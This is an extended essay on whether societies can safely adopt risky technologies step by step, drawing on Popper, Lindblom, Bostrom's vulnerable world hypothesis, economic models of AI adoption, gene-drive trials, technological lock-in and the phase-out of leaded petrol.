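Karl Popper gave the best-known philosophical defence of learning by small steps in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued for *piecemeal engineering*, in which a reformer picks one pressing evil, such as unemployment, changes an institution, and checks whether the change helped. He contrasted this with utopian engineering, in which a reformer designs an ideal society and rebuilds everything to match the plan. His main argument was that a government that changes everything at once can't tell which change caused which result, so it can't learn from its mistakes. He also thought that people agree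 more readily about what is intolerable than about what would be ideal.

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials already make policy roughly step by step. People often don't know how they rank two values until they have to choose between two actual policies, he wrote, so officials often can't follow the textbook advice to rank their values first and then choose the policy that best serves them. Instead, they compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one, and come back to the problem later. They can agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is good. Lindblom noted that American liberals supported wider old-age insurance because they wanted a stronger welfare state, while conservatives supported it because it would reduce unions' demands for private pensions.

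Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, point out that on Lindblom's account a society can correct errors without anyone intending to. Each group pursues its own interests and objects when a policy hurts it, and officials adjust. But the people who bear spillover risk are often foreigners or future generations, who can't easily object. Yehezkel Dror, another political scientist, objected in 1964 that muddling through suits only a society whose present policies are mostly satisfactory and whose problems and tools change slowly. A powerful new technology fails the last condition because it changes the tools suddenly.

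In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error for risky technologies. He was answering critics such as the economist David Pearce, who wanted a technology's problems solved before anyone introduced it. Wildavsky called this "trial without error" and thought it would forbid almost everything, because people discover many of these problems only by using the technology. It would also forbid technologies that prevent harm, since the same drug can save one patient and injure another. He wanted societies to accept small dangers to learn how to handle large ones, and to rely mostly on *resilience*, the ability to recover from surprises. His argument is persuasive for mistakes that a society survives.

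### Which errors can people correct?

The harm from a mistake depends on how many people it reaches, how badly it hurts them each year, how many years pass before anyone notices and acts, and how much damage remains afterwards. Trial and error is therefore safest when errors are small, visible, quick to appear and reversible. Morone and Woodhouse require only that the effects be bearable and that clear information about them arrive fairly soon.

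A long delay before a harm appears does the most damage when a technology spreads quickly. If use doubles every year and the harm takes ten years to appear, about a thousand times as many people will be exposed by then as at the start. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took some 25 years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. A technology can spread widely in less time than that. The National Research Council's *Technology* (1969) reports that Americans had barely 100,000 television sets in 1948, a million the next year, and 50 million a decade later.

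Some harms appear only when a technology is common. The United States had four petrol cars in 1895, and studying them would not have revealed smog. By 1968 there were about 80 million. So a small step also has to resemble the large one closely enough to reveal the large one's problems. The National Research Council recommended imagining each new technology at ten, a thousand and a million times its present scale, and installing monitors to catch slow changes early. It thought that better monitoring would have revealed the build-up of DDT sooner. But the British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what is wrong with it, so waiting for such evidence can make the problems harder to fix.

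Early pesticide use caused some harms that appeared quickly and others that appeared slowly. Soon after American orchardists began spraying in the 1870s, beekeepers complained that their bees were dying. Entomologists put a net over a tree with bees inside, sprayed it as usual, and found that most of the bees died. By the 1890s advisers were telling farmers to wait until the blossom was over, and orchardists, who needed the bees for pollination, quickly complied. Arsenic from the sprays built up in the soil more slowly. A few early tests were worrying, but reassuring results got more attention, and crop yields were rising. By the 1920s some orchard soils contained more than forty times the natural level of arsenic, and newly planted trees struggled to survive.

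Morone and Woodhouse concluded that trial and error had worked fairly well for pesticides, though they had expected it to fail. They judged that the average American consumer had less to fear from pesticides in the 1980s than in the 1960s. That is a modest standard, because exposure in the 1960s was high. Regulators also learned some of what they knew after pesticides had poisoned workers and killed wildlife.

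### How American regulators made errors safer

Morone and Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, ozone loss and global warming, and found that regulators had often done more than wait for errors. At their best, regulators first limited the damage an error could do and chose caution when they were unsure. Then they tested the most important risks and watched what happened in practice. As they learned more, they tightened or relaxed the rules.

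Research on recombinant DNA came closest to this ideal. In the mid-1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and people feared that altered bacteria would escape and cause epidemics. The US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and allowed others only in secure laboratories and with organisms unlikely to survive outside. Scientists then ran worst-case experiments under controlled conditions to see whether the feared dangers were real. The results were reassuring, and thousands of ordinary experiments caused no known illness. The institutes gradually dropped all the prohibitions and most of the other requirements. Biologists and their critics never had to agree whether people ought to alter living things.

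Nuclear regulators started with the same strategy. They required a containment building strong enough to hold the worst accident they considered credible. By the late 1960s, reactors had become so large that nobody could guarantee containment, so regulators concentrated on preventing accidents. They could always consider another precaution, but each one added to the cost. Testing couldn't show them which precautions were enough, since a meltdown can take many courses and a deliberate one would reveal only one of them. After the accident at Three Mile Island, they changed operators' training and the design of control panels. Their rules grew stricter over the years, whereas the rules for recombinant DNA grew looser. Morone and Woodhouse say this is because the risks of recombinant DNA were easier to contain and test.

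They also suggest ways to learn when information is unclear or slow to arrive. Officials can try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium, or run pilot programmes that isolate the effect of one policy.

Their evidence has gaps. They left out weapons and looked only at the United States, so the 1984 leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people, doesn't count against the American record. They admit that luck played a part and that some harms may not yet have appeared. At the time, no government had done more about global warming than fund research. But when the book first appeared in 1986, they thought international action on ozone was unlikely, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol the following year.

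### Bostrom's urn

A good record of recovering from errors is weak evidence that a society can safely adopt a technology whose first serious error is a catastrophe. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology.

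Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent acts that more than 99 percent of their people strongly oppose, and countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

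He describes four types of vulnerability, and small steps fail differently in each.

| Type | What makes the world vulnerable | Bostrom's example | Why small steps fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Nobody can recall the method once it is known |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by causing enormous damage | Nuclear forces that an enemy could wipe out by striking first | A state that waits to learn more may be destroyed |
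| 2b | Very many people gain by causing slight damage | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | No single step looks like a serious error |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | The first error is also the last |

The Manhattan Project shows how people might face the last type. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In their own calculations, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb wrongly assumed that lithium-7, a form of lithium, would not contribute to the blast. Bostrom thinks people were lucky that the error was in the Castle Bravo calculations and not in the ones about the atmosphere.

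Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. Past survival gives only limited reassurance. If one ball in a thousand were black, a civilisation would still have about a 37 percent chance of drawing a thousand balls without finding one. The image of drawing balls may exaggerate the danger in one respect, since inventors can partly foresee what they will make, and many technologies become dangerous only after years of development. Bostrom distinguishes a bomb that is easy to make from one that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and the harder one might leave most cities standing.

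The first type is also a problem for people who want cultural change first, because the change, like moral enhancement, would have to reach almost everyone. Bostrom therefore sees limited promise in changing people's motives. He suggests some targeted measures, such as having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA-making machine. But a general defence would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world, perhaps before the dangerous technology arrived. That would be a huge step, and a society might find it very hard to reverse.

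### An example with two periods

A simple example shows when a small step protects a society. Suppose a technology is harmful with probability *p* and otherwise harmless. Full use brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods if the technology is harmless, and a total loss of 100 if it is harmful. Adopting it fully now is then worth 20(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 20 − 120*p*. This is better than never adopting it if *p* is below 1/6, or about 17 percent.

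Now suppose scientists will discover the truth by the end of the first period without anyone using the technology. A society that waits loses the first period's gain, but it can adopt in the second period if the technology is harmless. Waiting is worth 10(1 − *p*), which is more than adopting now whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, adopting now is still better than never adopting, but waiting is better than both.

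If people can find out whether a technology is harmful only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting. They could run a trial at one tenth of full scale. Suppose the trial reveals whether the technology is harmful, and any harm is also one tenth of the full loss. A harmless technology then brings a gain of 1 in the first period and 10 in the second, while a harmful one causes a loss of 10. If the probability of harm is *p*, the trial has an expected value of 11(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 11 − 21*p*, and it is better than full adoption when *p* is above 1/11.

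But if any use risks the whole loss, as with a pathogen that can spread from one leak, the trial is worth 11(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 11 − 111*p*. This is always less than the value of full adoption, because the society runs the same risk for a smaller gain. So if full adoption is too dangerous, the trial is too.

| Choice | Value if *p* is 5% | Value if *p* is 12% | Value if *p* is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
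| Adopt fully now | 14 | 5.6 | −16 |
| Wait, if the truth emerges without use | 9.5 | 8.8 | 7 |
| One-tenth trial, harm scales with its size | 9.95 | 8.48 | 4.7 |
| One-tenth trial, any use risks the whole loss | 5.45 | −2.32 | −22.3 |

The trial also has to be informative. A country with four cars, for example, would not learn from them that widespread driving causes smog. Suppose the trial's harm scales with its size, but it reveals the harm of a harmful technology only one time in ten, and the society adopts fully whenever it sees no harm. The trial is then worth 11 − 102*p*, which is less than full adoption is worth at any *p* that would make either worthwhile.

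People with different values can also agree on a good trial. Suppose *p* is 10 percent, and one person puts the full loss at 100 while another, who cares more about wildlife, puts it at 900. Full adoption is worth 8 to the first and −72 to the second, but the one-tenth trial is worth 8.9 to the first and 0.9 to the second. Both prefer the trial to full adoption and to doing nothing. If the trial could cause the whole loss, they would no longer both prefer it.

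In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody could restore it afterwards and people might later learn more about its value. They showed that even a planner who doesn't mind risk should sometimes hold back from a development whose expected benefits exceed its expected costs, because waiting has *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In the example, if *p* is 12 percent, adopting now is worth 5.6, but waiting for the scientists is worth 8.8.

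Option value favours delay only if useful information will arrive and the option will still exist later. Waiting may also cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of people whom a new medicine would have saved.

### How fast should adoption go?

The example has only two periods. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled gradual adoption across many industries. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster, such as generative AI. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some industries won't be able to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's power. People learn about the risk just by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one.

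In their illustration, the probability of an eventual disaster starts at 20 percent, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. Society should therefore begin with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as it grows more confident, slowly at first and then faster.

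A society may do better to adopt a new technology more slowly if that technology improves faster. In the model, if the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the new one at 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

This happens because the model discounts later output at 4 percent a year. A permanent stream that grows at 2.6 percent a year is then worth 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times its current yearly value, while one that grows at 3.8 percent is worth 500 times its current yearly value. Faster growth therefore makes a year of lost benefits a smaller part of the total, but it makes permanent damage much worse because that damage grows along with the technology.

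The figure of almost 60 years is fragile because it depends on a growth rate very close to the discount rate. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, the effect reverses, and faster growth favours faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman call the paper a first attempt and acknowledge huge uncertainty about the parameters.

The argument about firms is stronger. A firm that bears only part of the damage from a technology will tend to adopt it too early. Industries may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-made disinformation that harms democracy. A uniform tax on the technology would slow adoption in every industry but couldn't change the order. Regulators could change it by banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date.

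Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption that people can learn about a technology's harms just by waiting, which he calls "lab learning". In his model, people discover harms only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose, for illustration, that a technology brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does damage worth 40 in each. If society could learn nothing along the way, it should adopt the technology only when the probability of harm, *p*, is below 25 percent. If a period of full use would reveal whether the technology is harmful, and society could then stop, adoption would be worth 10 − 40*p* in the first period and 10(1 − *p*) in the second. The total is 20 − 50*p*, so the chance to learn makes adoption worthwhile up to a 40 percent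 probability of harm.

The result depends on society being able to stop using the technology. Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, an optimist who expects to learn through use should be more cautious, because bad news would come too late to help. A pessimist may have reason to adopt a little if good news could justify adopting more later.

Whether a society should learn from laboratory tests or from early use depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for drugs and buildings, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change people's behaviour over several years. His case for adopting quickly is weak for harms that appear decades after exposure, like those of asbestos. Acemoglu and Lensman agree that people might learn from early use, and they suggest that later work study experiments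 in a few industries.

Both models also assume a single planner who already knows how to weigh benefits against damage. Real societies disagree about those weights, so the models can't replace the agreement on a particular step that Lindblom described.

### Making a gene drive testable

Gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, are hard to try on a small scale. They are very attractive as a way to fight malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. In 2018 scientists at Imperial College London reported that a gene drive had wiped out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within 7 to 11 generations. *Precaution and governance of emerging technologies* (2016) describes hopes that such drives could end mosquito-borne diseases and protect endangered species, and fears that they could harm whole ecosystems.

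A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If the copying is perfect, mating is random and the drive does its carriers no harm, offspring are free of the drive only if they inherit an ordinary copy from each parent. The share of ordinary copies is therefore squared in each generation. If 1 percent of copies carry the drive at first, the ordinary share falls from 0.99 to 0.99² after one generation, 0.99⁴ after two and less than 0.01 after nine. Real drives spread less efficiently, but a small release can still have a very large effect.

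Engineers have tried to design gene drives that stop spreading. In 2019 Charleston Noble, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues described a *daisy-chain drive*, which divides the machinery into separate links. In a version with three links, A, B and C, C causes the insect to copy B, and B causes it to copy A, which carries the useful change. Nothing copies C, so only about half of a carrier's offspring inherit it, and it gradually dies out. Then B stops spreading, and later A does too. Other designs spread only when they are already common in a population, so people could in principle remove them by releasing enough wild insects.

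Such a design makes the possible harm of a trial more proportional to the trial's size. It could still fail if a rare genetic accident joined the links into a loop that keeps copying itself. Researchers testing a drive that fades could learn whether the altered gene works outdoors and what local predators do when mosquitoes become scarce. They would learn less about how a drive that doesn't fade might behave after years of spreading across a continent.

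Esvelt also wants the people who live near a release to have a say from the beginning. In 2016 he began asking residents of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands off Massachusetts, about releasing mice engineered to resist Lyme disease. The plan didn't use a gene drive, and residents preferred mice altered only with DNA from the same species of mouse. An island community can give fairly meaningful consent because the mice are likely to stay there. A village in West Africa has no authority to accept a self-spreading drive on behalf of the next country, where it could also spread.

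Target Malaria, a research consortium with funding from the Gates Foundation, took the step-by-step approach in Burkina Faso. Its researchers planned to release sterile male mosquitoes first, then fertile males whose genetic change would fade from the population, and to consider a gene drive only after that. They sought agreement from whole villages because they couldn't get consent from everyone a mosquito might bite. In 2019 they released several thousand genetically modified sterile males in the village of Bana. These survived less well and travelled less far than their unmodified siblings, which was useful information for planning more ambitious releases.

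In August 2025 the team released the second kind of mosquito in the village of Souroukoudingan, with approval from national regulators. These males fathered mostly sons and carried no gene drive. About a week later, the authorities sealed the project's insect facilities. The military government then stopped all of Target Malaria's work in the country and ordered its modified mosquitoes destroyed. Local campaigners had called the technology unpredictable and ethically troubling, and false claims about the project had circulated online.

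The trial's design made the government's decision easy to carry out, because officials could close the laboratory and any altered genes left outside would fade. If the insects had carried a self-spreading drive, closing the laboratory would have done little to stop the genes from spreading. But no report of harm from the mosquitoes had prompted the halt, and it ended the trial before people could learn much. Learning by small steps requires political permission that lasts until the results arrive, and agreement from one village and one regulator didn't secure that.

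In October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature narrowly rejected a call for a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wildlife. Work continued in Tanzania, where researchers reported in December that mosquitoes they had modified in a secure laboratory could block malaria parasites taken from local children. They had designed the genetic change so that it could later become part of a gene drive, but had left out a component it would need to spread.

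## When do early steps close off later choices?

Officials in Burkina Faso could end the mosquito trial quickly because nobody yet depended on the insects. A successful technology becomes much harder to withdraw as people buy equipment that fits it, learn the skills it requires and pass laws that assume its use. Incrementalists therefore need to know which early steps make turning back harder.

### How an early lead becomes lock-in

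In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur built a simple model of this process. He published its best-known version in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning that each adoption makes the chosen technology more valuable to later adopters, perhaps because engineers learn from its use.

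Suppose half the adopters value technology A at 10 and B at 8, the other half value B at 10 and A at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. If A is three adopters ahead, its lead adds 1.5, so someone who prefers B compares 9.5 for A with 10 for B and chooses B. If A is five ahead, its lead adds 2.5, so the same person compares 10.5 for A with 10 for B and chooses A. That choice increases A's lead, so everyone who arrives later chooses A too. The same happens with any lead of more than four adopters.

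Until one technology leads by five adopters, each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Reaching that lead takes 25 adopters on average, and each technology has an even chance of getting there first. If the first adopter happens to prefer A, A's chance of winning rises to 60 percent. If the first three do, it rises to 80 percent. The order in which a few dozen people need new equipment can therefore determine which technology a market of millions uses.

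The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose the people who prefer A value B at only 7 instead of 8. A is now better for the population as a whole, since its average starting value is 9 and B's is 8.5, but B still wins about 42 percent of the time. In another version of the model, all adopters have the same tastes, but B improves faster with use:

| Number of earlier adopters | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
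|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next adopter | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B to the next adopter | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter would get 10 from A or 4 from B, so they choose A. The second would get slightly more than 10 from A and still only 4 from B. Nobody ever chooses B, although the first 100 adopters would have got a total of 1,885 if they had all chosen B, compared with 1,495 from A.

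Small subsidies stop working after lock-in. In the example with two groups, when A is five ahead, a subsidy of just over 0.5 would persuade someone who prefers B to choose it, but when A is 20 ahead, the subsidy has to be more than 8. Arthur warned that if a government tried to keep both technologies in use, a subsidy large enough to revive the loser might drive out the winner.

Arthur's model doesn't fit every technology. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams, which leaves room for other sources of electricity. Two technologies can also share a market if the gains from wider use run out early enough. Adopters in the model can't wait, plan ahead or make agreements with one another, though real buyers sometimes can.

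### The QWERTY keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard layout. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, who began working on a typewriter in the 1860s. The machine's metal typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams. Remington took over manufacture in 1873. Other makers soon found ways to avoid the jams, and some sold a keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 percent of English words.

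QWERTY was hardly entrenched in 1880, when Americans owned perhaps 5,000 typewriters that used it. David argues that touch typing entrenched it. Teachers developed the method in the late 1880s for Remington's QWERTY keyboard, so offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that most offices had. Because manufacturers could change their keys cheaply but typists couldn't easily unlearn a habit, the main rival makers began to offer QWERTY as well between 1895 and 1905.

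David called QWERTY "the wrong system". He cited wartime US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s and gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. But Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. They distrusted the Navy's experiments, which Dvorak himself may have helped to run, and cited studies that put his layout's advantage at 2 to 6 percent. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further, finding that the national versions of QWERTY were efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

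In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert thinks David's central claim still partly holds. He reports an estimate by the design expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives. He also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation of how typing teachers helped QWERTY win.

Even if Norman is right, few typists have much reason to switch. Someone who types for an hour a day would save about six minutes. If relearning took 100 hours, it would take 1,000 working days to recover the time. So although QWERTY is a fair example of an early accident that lasted, it doesn't show that such accidents do serious damage.

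### Which kinds of lock-in could people have avoided?

In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of their critique, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the past influences the future. They dispute the claim that markets trap people in bad choices they could have avoided. Some path dependence harms nobody. For example, it makes little difference which side of the road a country drives on, as long as everyone uses the same one. In other cases people regret an earlier choice, but they couldn't have foreseen the problem, or changing now would cost more than it was worth. Liebowitz and Margolis think only avoidable losses count as market failures, and they say nobody has demonstrated one.

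Part of their reasoning is that a business can profit by preventing a bad outcome. In the example where B improves faster, a firm that owned B could pay early adopters to choose it. The first would need 6 to make up the difference from A, the second 5.7, and so on, until the twenty-first needed nothing. These payments would total 63, and the firm could then charge later adopters a good price for a much better technology. This works only if someone owns B and knows in advance how much it will improve.

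Britain's small coal wagons suggest that avoidable losses do occur. They suited the nineteenth-century railways, but in 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them as "silly little bobtailed carriages". Collieries and other firms owned many of them, the law protected those owners, and a railway would have gained little from larger wagons until most of the small ones had gone. The small wagons survived until the government nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War. Puffert cites Peter Scott's calculation that modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. Puffert thinks this probably meets Liebowitz and Margolis's standard for an avoidable loss, although nobody has worked out what it would have cost to change the ownership rules earlier.

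A government can make a reasonable choice about a risky technology and still leave its successors with a reactor design or a waste problem that they can't easily escape, so it isn't enough to ask whether earlier decision-makers were at fault. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David replied to his critics that the lessons for policy were subtler than they assumed. One such lesson is to learn more before everyone commits to the same technology.

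### Submarines and power stations

The nuclear industry shows what can happen when buyers commit too early. In the early 1950s, engineers were working on reactors cooled by ordinary water, heavy water, gas or liquid metal. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and put most of its effort into designs that used ordinary, or "light", water. When the American government wanted to quickly show the world a peaceful use of atomic energy, the Navy's engineers had a design they could adapt. They helped build the power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began supplying electricity in 1957.

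Cowan argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water reactors came to dominate largely because they were adopted early and developed heavily. Each new plant gave engineers more experience with the design, which made it the sensible choice for the next buyer. He thinks other designs might have been better if they had received as much work.

Electricity companies also ordered nuclear plants faster than they learned what the plants cost. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold 14 plants at fixed prices, lost a lot of money on them, and gave electricity companies the impression that nuclear power was cheap. Many companies then ordered plants without a fixed price. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the true costs of the earliest commercial plants became available only after companies had ordered most of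 the plants that now exist. This was not step-by-step adoption, because companies committed to more plants before they had seen the results of the earlier ones.

Cowan's evidence that an early naval choice helped light water to win is stronger than the evidence that another type of reactor would have been better. Britain developed gas-cooled reactors, and one of them, Dungeness B, didn't supply electricity until 1983, 18 years after its owners ordered it. The next power reactor Britain built after that series used light water. Canada was more successful with heavy water. Stronger evidence that an alternative would have been better is hard to obtain because nobody gave the alternatives an equal chance.

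### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

The *Collingridge dilemma*, named after the technology policy researcher David Collingridge, is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what is wrong with it. He proposed a remedy in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

Like Wildavsky, Collingridge preferred trial and error to proof of safety in advance. He assumed that decision-makers would often be wrong, and wanted their mistakes to be easy to discover and correct. He favoured flexible designs, small units and decisions spread among many people, and he wanted societies to keep rival technologies available in case the preferred one failed.

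The size of the units makes a large difference to how easily a country can change course. Suppose it needs 1,000 megawatts of new capacity. It could build one plant over ten years, and discover any flaw in the finished plant only after spending nearly all the money. Or it could build ten plants of 10 megawatts each, run them for a year, and correct the design before ordering the other 90. If the design proved unworkable, the country would have wasted about a tenth as much money.

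But flexibility has drawbacks. Large plants are often cheaper per unit of power, and someone has to fund a rival technology while it is still inferior, just as B's owner would have to spend 63. Variety can also be a burden. Australia and Argentina each have three regional railway gauges, and where the gauges meet, passengers and freight have to change trains, or trains have to change wheels. Collingridge's advice is best for technologies that people don't yet understand and might seriously regret, and less useful for those such as railway gauges, where most of the benefit comes from everyone making the same choice.

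His remedy also works only before the technology becomes entrenched, and entrenchment isn't just a matter of equipment.

### How organisations keep a system going

The American historian Thomas Hughes used the term *technological momentum* for the way large systems become harder to redirect as they age. He thought that as a system matures, society has less influence over it and is more influenced by it. A mature system includes engineers whose careers depend on it, firms with money invested in it, and officials who know how to regulate it.

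In a 1969 article, Hughes gave an example from the German chemical industry. Before and during the First World War, engineers at BASF learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure. After the war the company had skilled staff and expensive equipment with too little to do, so it used similar methods to make methanol and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s oil was so cheap that the synthetic petrol lost money. IG Farben, which BASF had by then joined, could have abandoned it, but in December 1933 it made an agreement with the new Nazi government, which wanted fuel for rearmament and guaranteed a price and a market. IG Farben's managers had a strong reason to welcome a customer they might otherwise have avoided, though Hughes didn't claim that the chemistry forced them to make the agreement.

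Unruh's account of carbon lock-in also includes governments. He called the combination of technologies and institutions a *techno-institutional complex*, such as the American electricity industry. Regulators let electricity companies earn a return on the power stations they built, so the companies built more. Larger stations made electricity cheaper, customers bought more appliances, and regulators approved further stations to meet the demand. Roads worked similarly. From 1956 Americans paid for interstate highways largely through a tax on petrol, so more driving raised more money for roads, which encouraged more driving.

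These loops could make societies dependent on fossil fuels without any participant wanting that outcome. Regulators wanted reliable power, companies wanted profits, and drivers wanted to get to work. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a similar theoretical loop for AI, in which people save effort by accepting a system's answers without checking them, until shared standards of checking decline.

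### When acceptable steps lead to an unwanted result

People who oppose a technology often say that one step will lead to the next. The American law professor Eugene Volokh took this worry seriously in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) and asked how one step could lead to another. He focused on cases where someone supports a modest step and opposes a further one, but fears that the first will help other people to take the second.

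It can lower the cost of the further step. A city that has paid for traffic cameras can add face recognition more cheaply than a city without them. Suppose the cameras would cost each voter 10 and face recognition another 2, and the voters fall into three groups:

| Share of voters | Value they put on cameras | Value they put on adding face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15 | −20 |
| 30% | 12 | 4 |
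| 30% | 0 | 5 |

If the council offers cameras and face recognition together for 12, only the voters in the middle row gain, and the plan loses by 70 to 30. If it offers cameras alone, voters in the top two rows support them, and they win by 70 to 30. Once the cameras are up, voters in the bottom two rows support adding face recognition, which wins by 60 to 40. The city has then adopted a plan that 70 percent of its voters would have rejected as a package, although a majority supported each step.

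Voters in the largest group might foresee this and vote against the cameras, but then they would go without cameras they wanted. They would do better with a rule they could rely on, such as one requiring a two-thirds majority before the city adds face recognition. The city could also buy cameras too crude to recognise a face, so that adding face recognition later would still be expensive.

A first step may also change attitudes. Many people treat what the law allows as evidence of what is right, so legal permission can make a practice seem acceptable to people who had no firm view before. San Franciscans approved of the bottle ban as soon as it took effect, which suggests that attitudes can change quickly.

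Some changes are too small for busy voters and legislators to resist, or even notice. People compare each new proposal with the current situation, not with the situation ten steps earlier. If each of ten steps removes 5 percent of what remains of some protection, about 60 percent of it is left at the end, though perhaps no single step seemed worth opposing.

Finally, a step can shift political power by creating an industry that lobbies for further steps, or by weakening the groups that would have resisted them. Germany's guaranteed price for solar power created thousands of firms and panel owners with a reason to defend the policy. This is the same mechanism as a slippery slope, though people who like solar power wouldn't call it that, and incrementalists often count on it.

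A slippery slope argument is weak if it lacks a stated mechanism or depends on many uncertain links. Four steps that each have a 70 percent chance of following from the last have only a 24 percent chance of all happening. The argument is also weak if the feared result would probably happen anyway, since only the added risk counts against the first step. If that step brings a benefit of 5 and the feared result would do harm of 100, the step is worth taking if it raises the probability of that result by less than five percentage points.

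Embryo testing in Britain shows that a society can expand its use of a technology and still keep limits on it. Clinics began testing embryos around 1990 to avoid serious childhood diseases. Critics had predicted this kind of expansion, and in 2006 the regulator agreed to allow tests for inherited cancers that usually appear in adulthood and don't affect every carrier. But British law still forbids parents to choose a child's sex for non-medical reasons. This limit has probably lasted because the law states it clearly and a single regulator licenses every clinic.

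### What it takes to reverse an entrenched technology

Early choices rarely lock a society in completely. In 1886, workers in the American South changed more than 11,000 miles of railway to a gauge compatible with the rest of the country's in about two days, mostly by moving one rail inwards by three inches. The railway companies had agreed on a date and prepared for months. In Spain, by contrast, the cost of converting the network to the standard gauge has ruled out full conversion. Puffert reports an estimate of $5 billion.

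Leaded petrol took much longer to phase out. Thomas Midgley discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and American garages began selling the fuel in 1923. The next year several refinery workers died of lead poisoning. Public health experts warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public, but a government committee found no good reason for a ban. Refiners and carmakers then designed fuels and engines around the additive for half a century.

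This history only partly fits Collingridge's dilemma. Experts had identified the danger while the technology was still easy to stop, but the government demanded proof of a harm that develops slowly and could appear only with wide use.

American regulators began to limit lead in petrol in 1973. From 1975 most new cars had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so carmakers also needed unleaded fuel. Old cars wore out, and refiners who cut lead early could sell their unused allowances to others. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a sharp cut in the mid-1980s would cost about $600 million a year and bring benefits several times as large. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021,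 but nobody could undo the harm to people who had grown up breathing the fumes.

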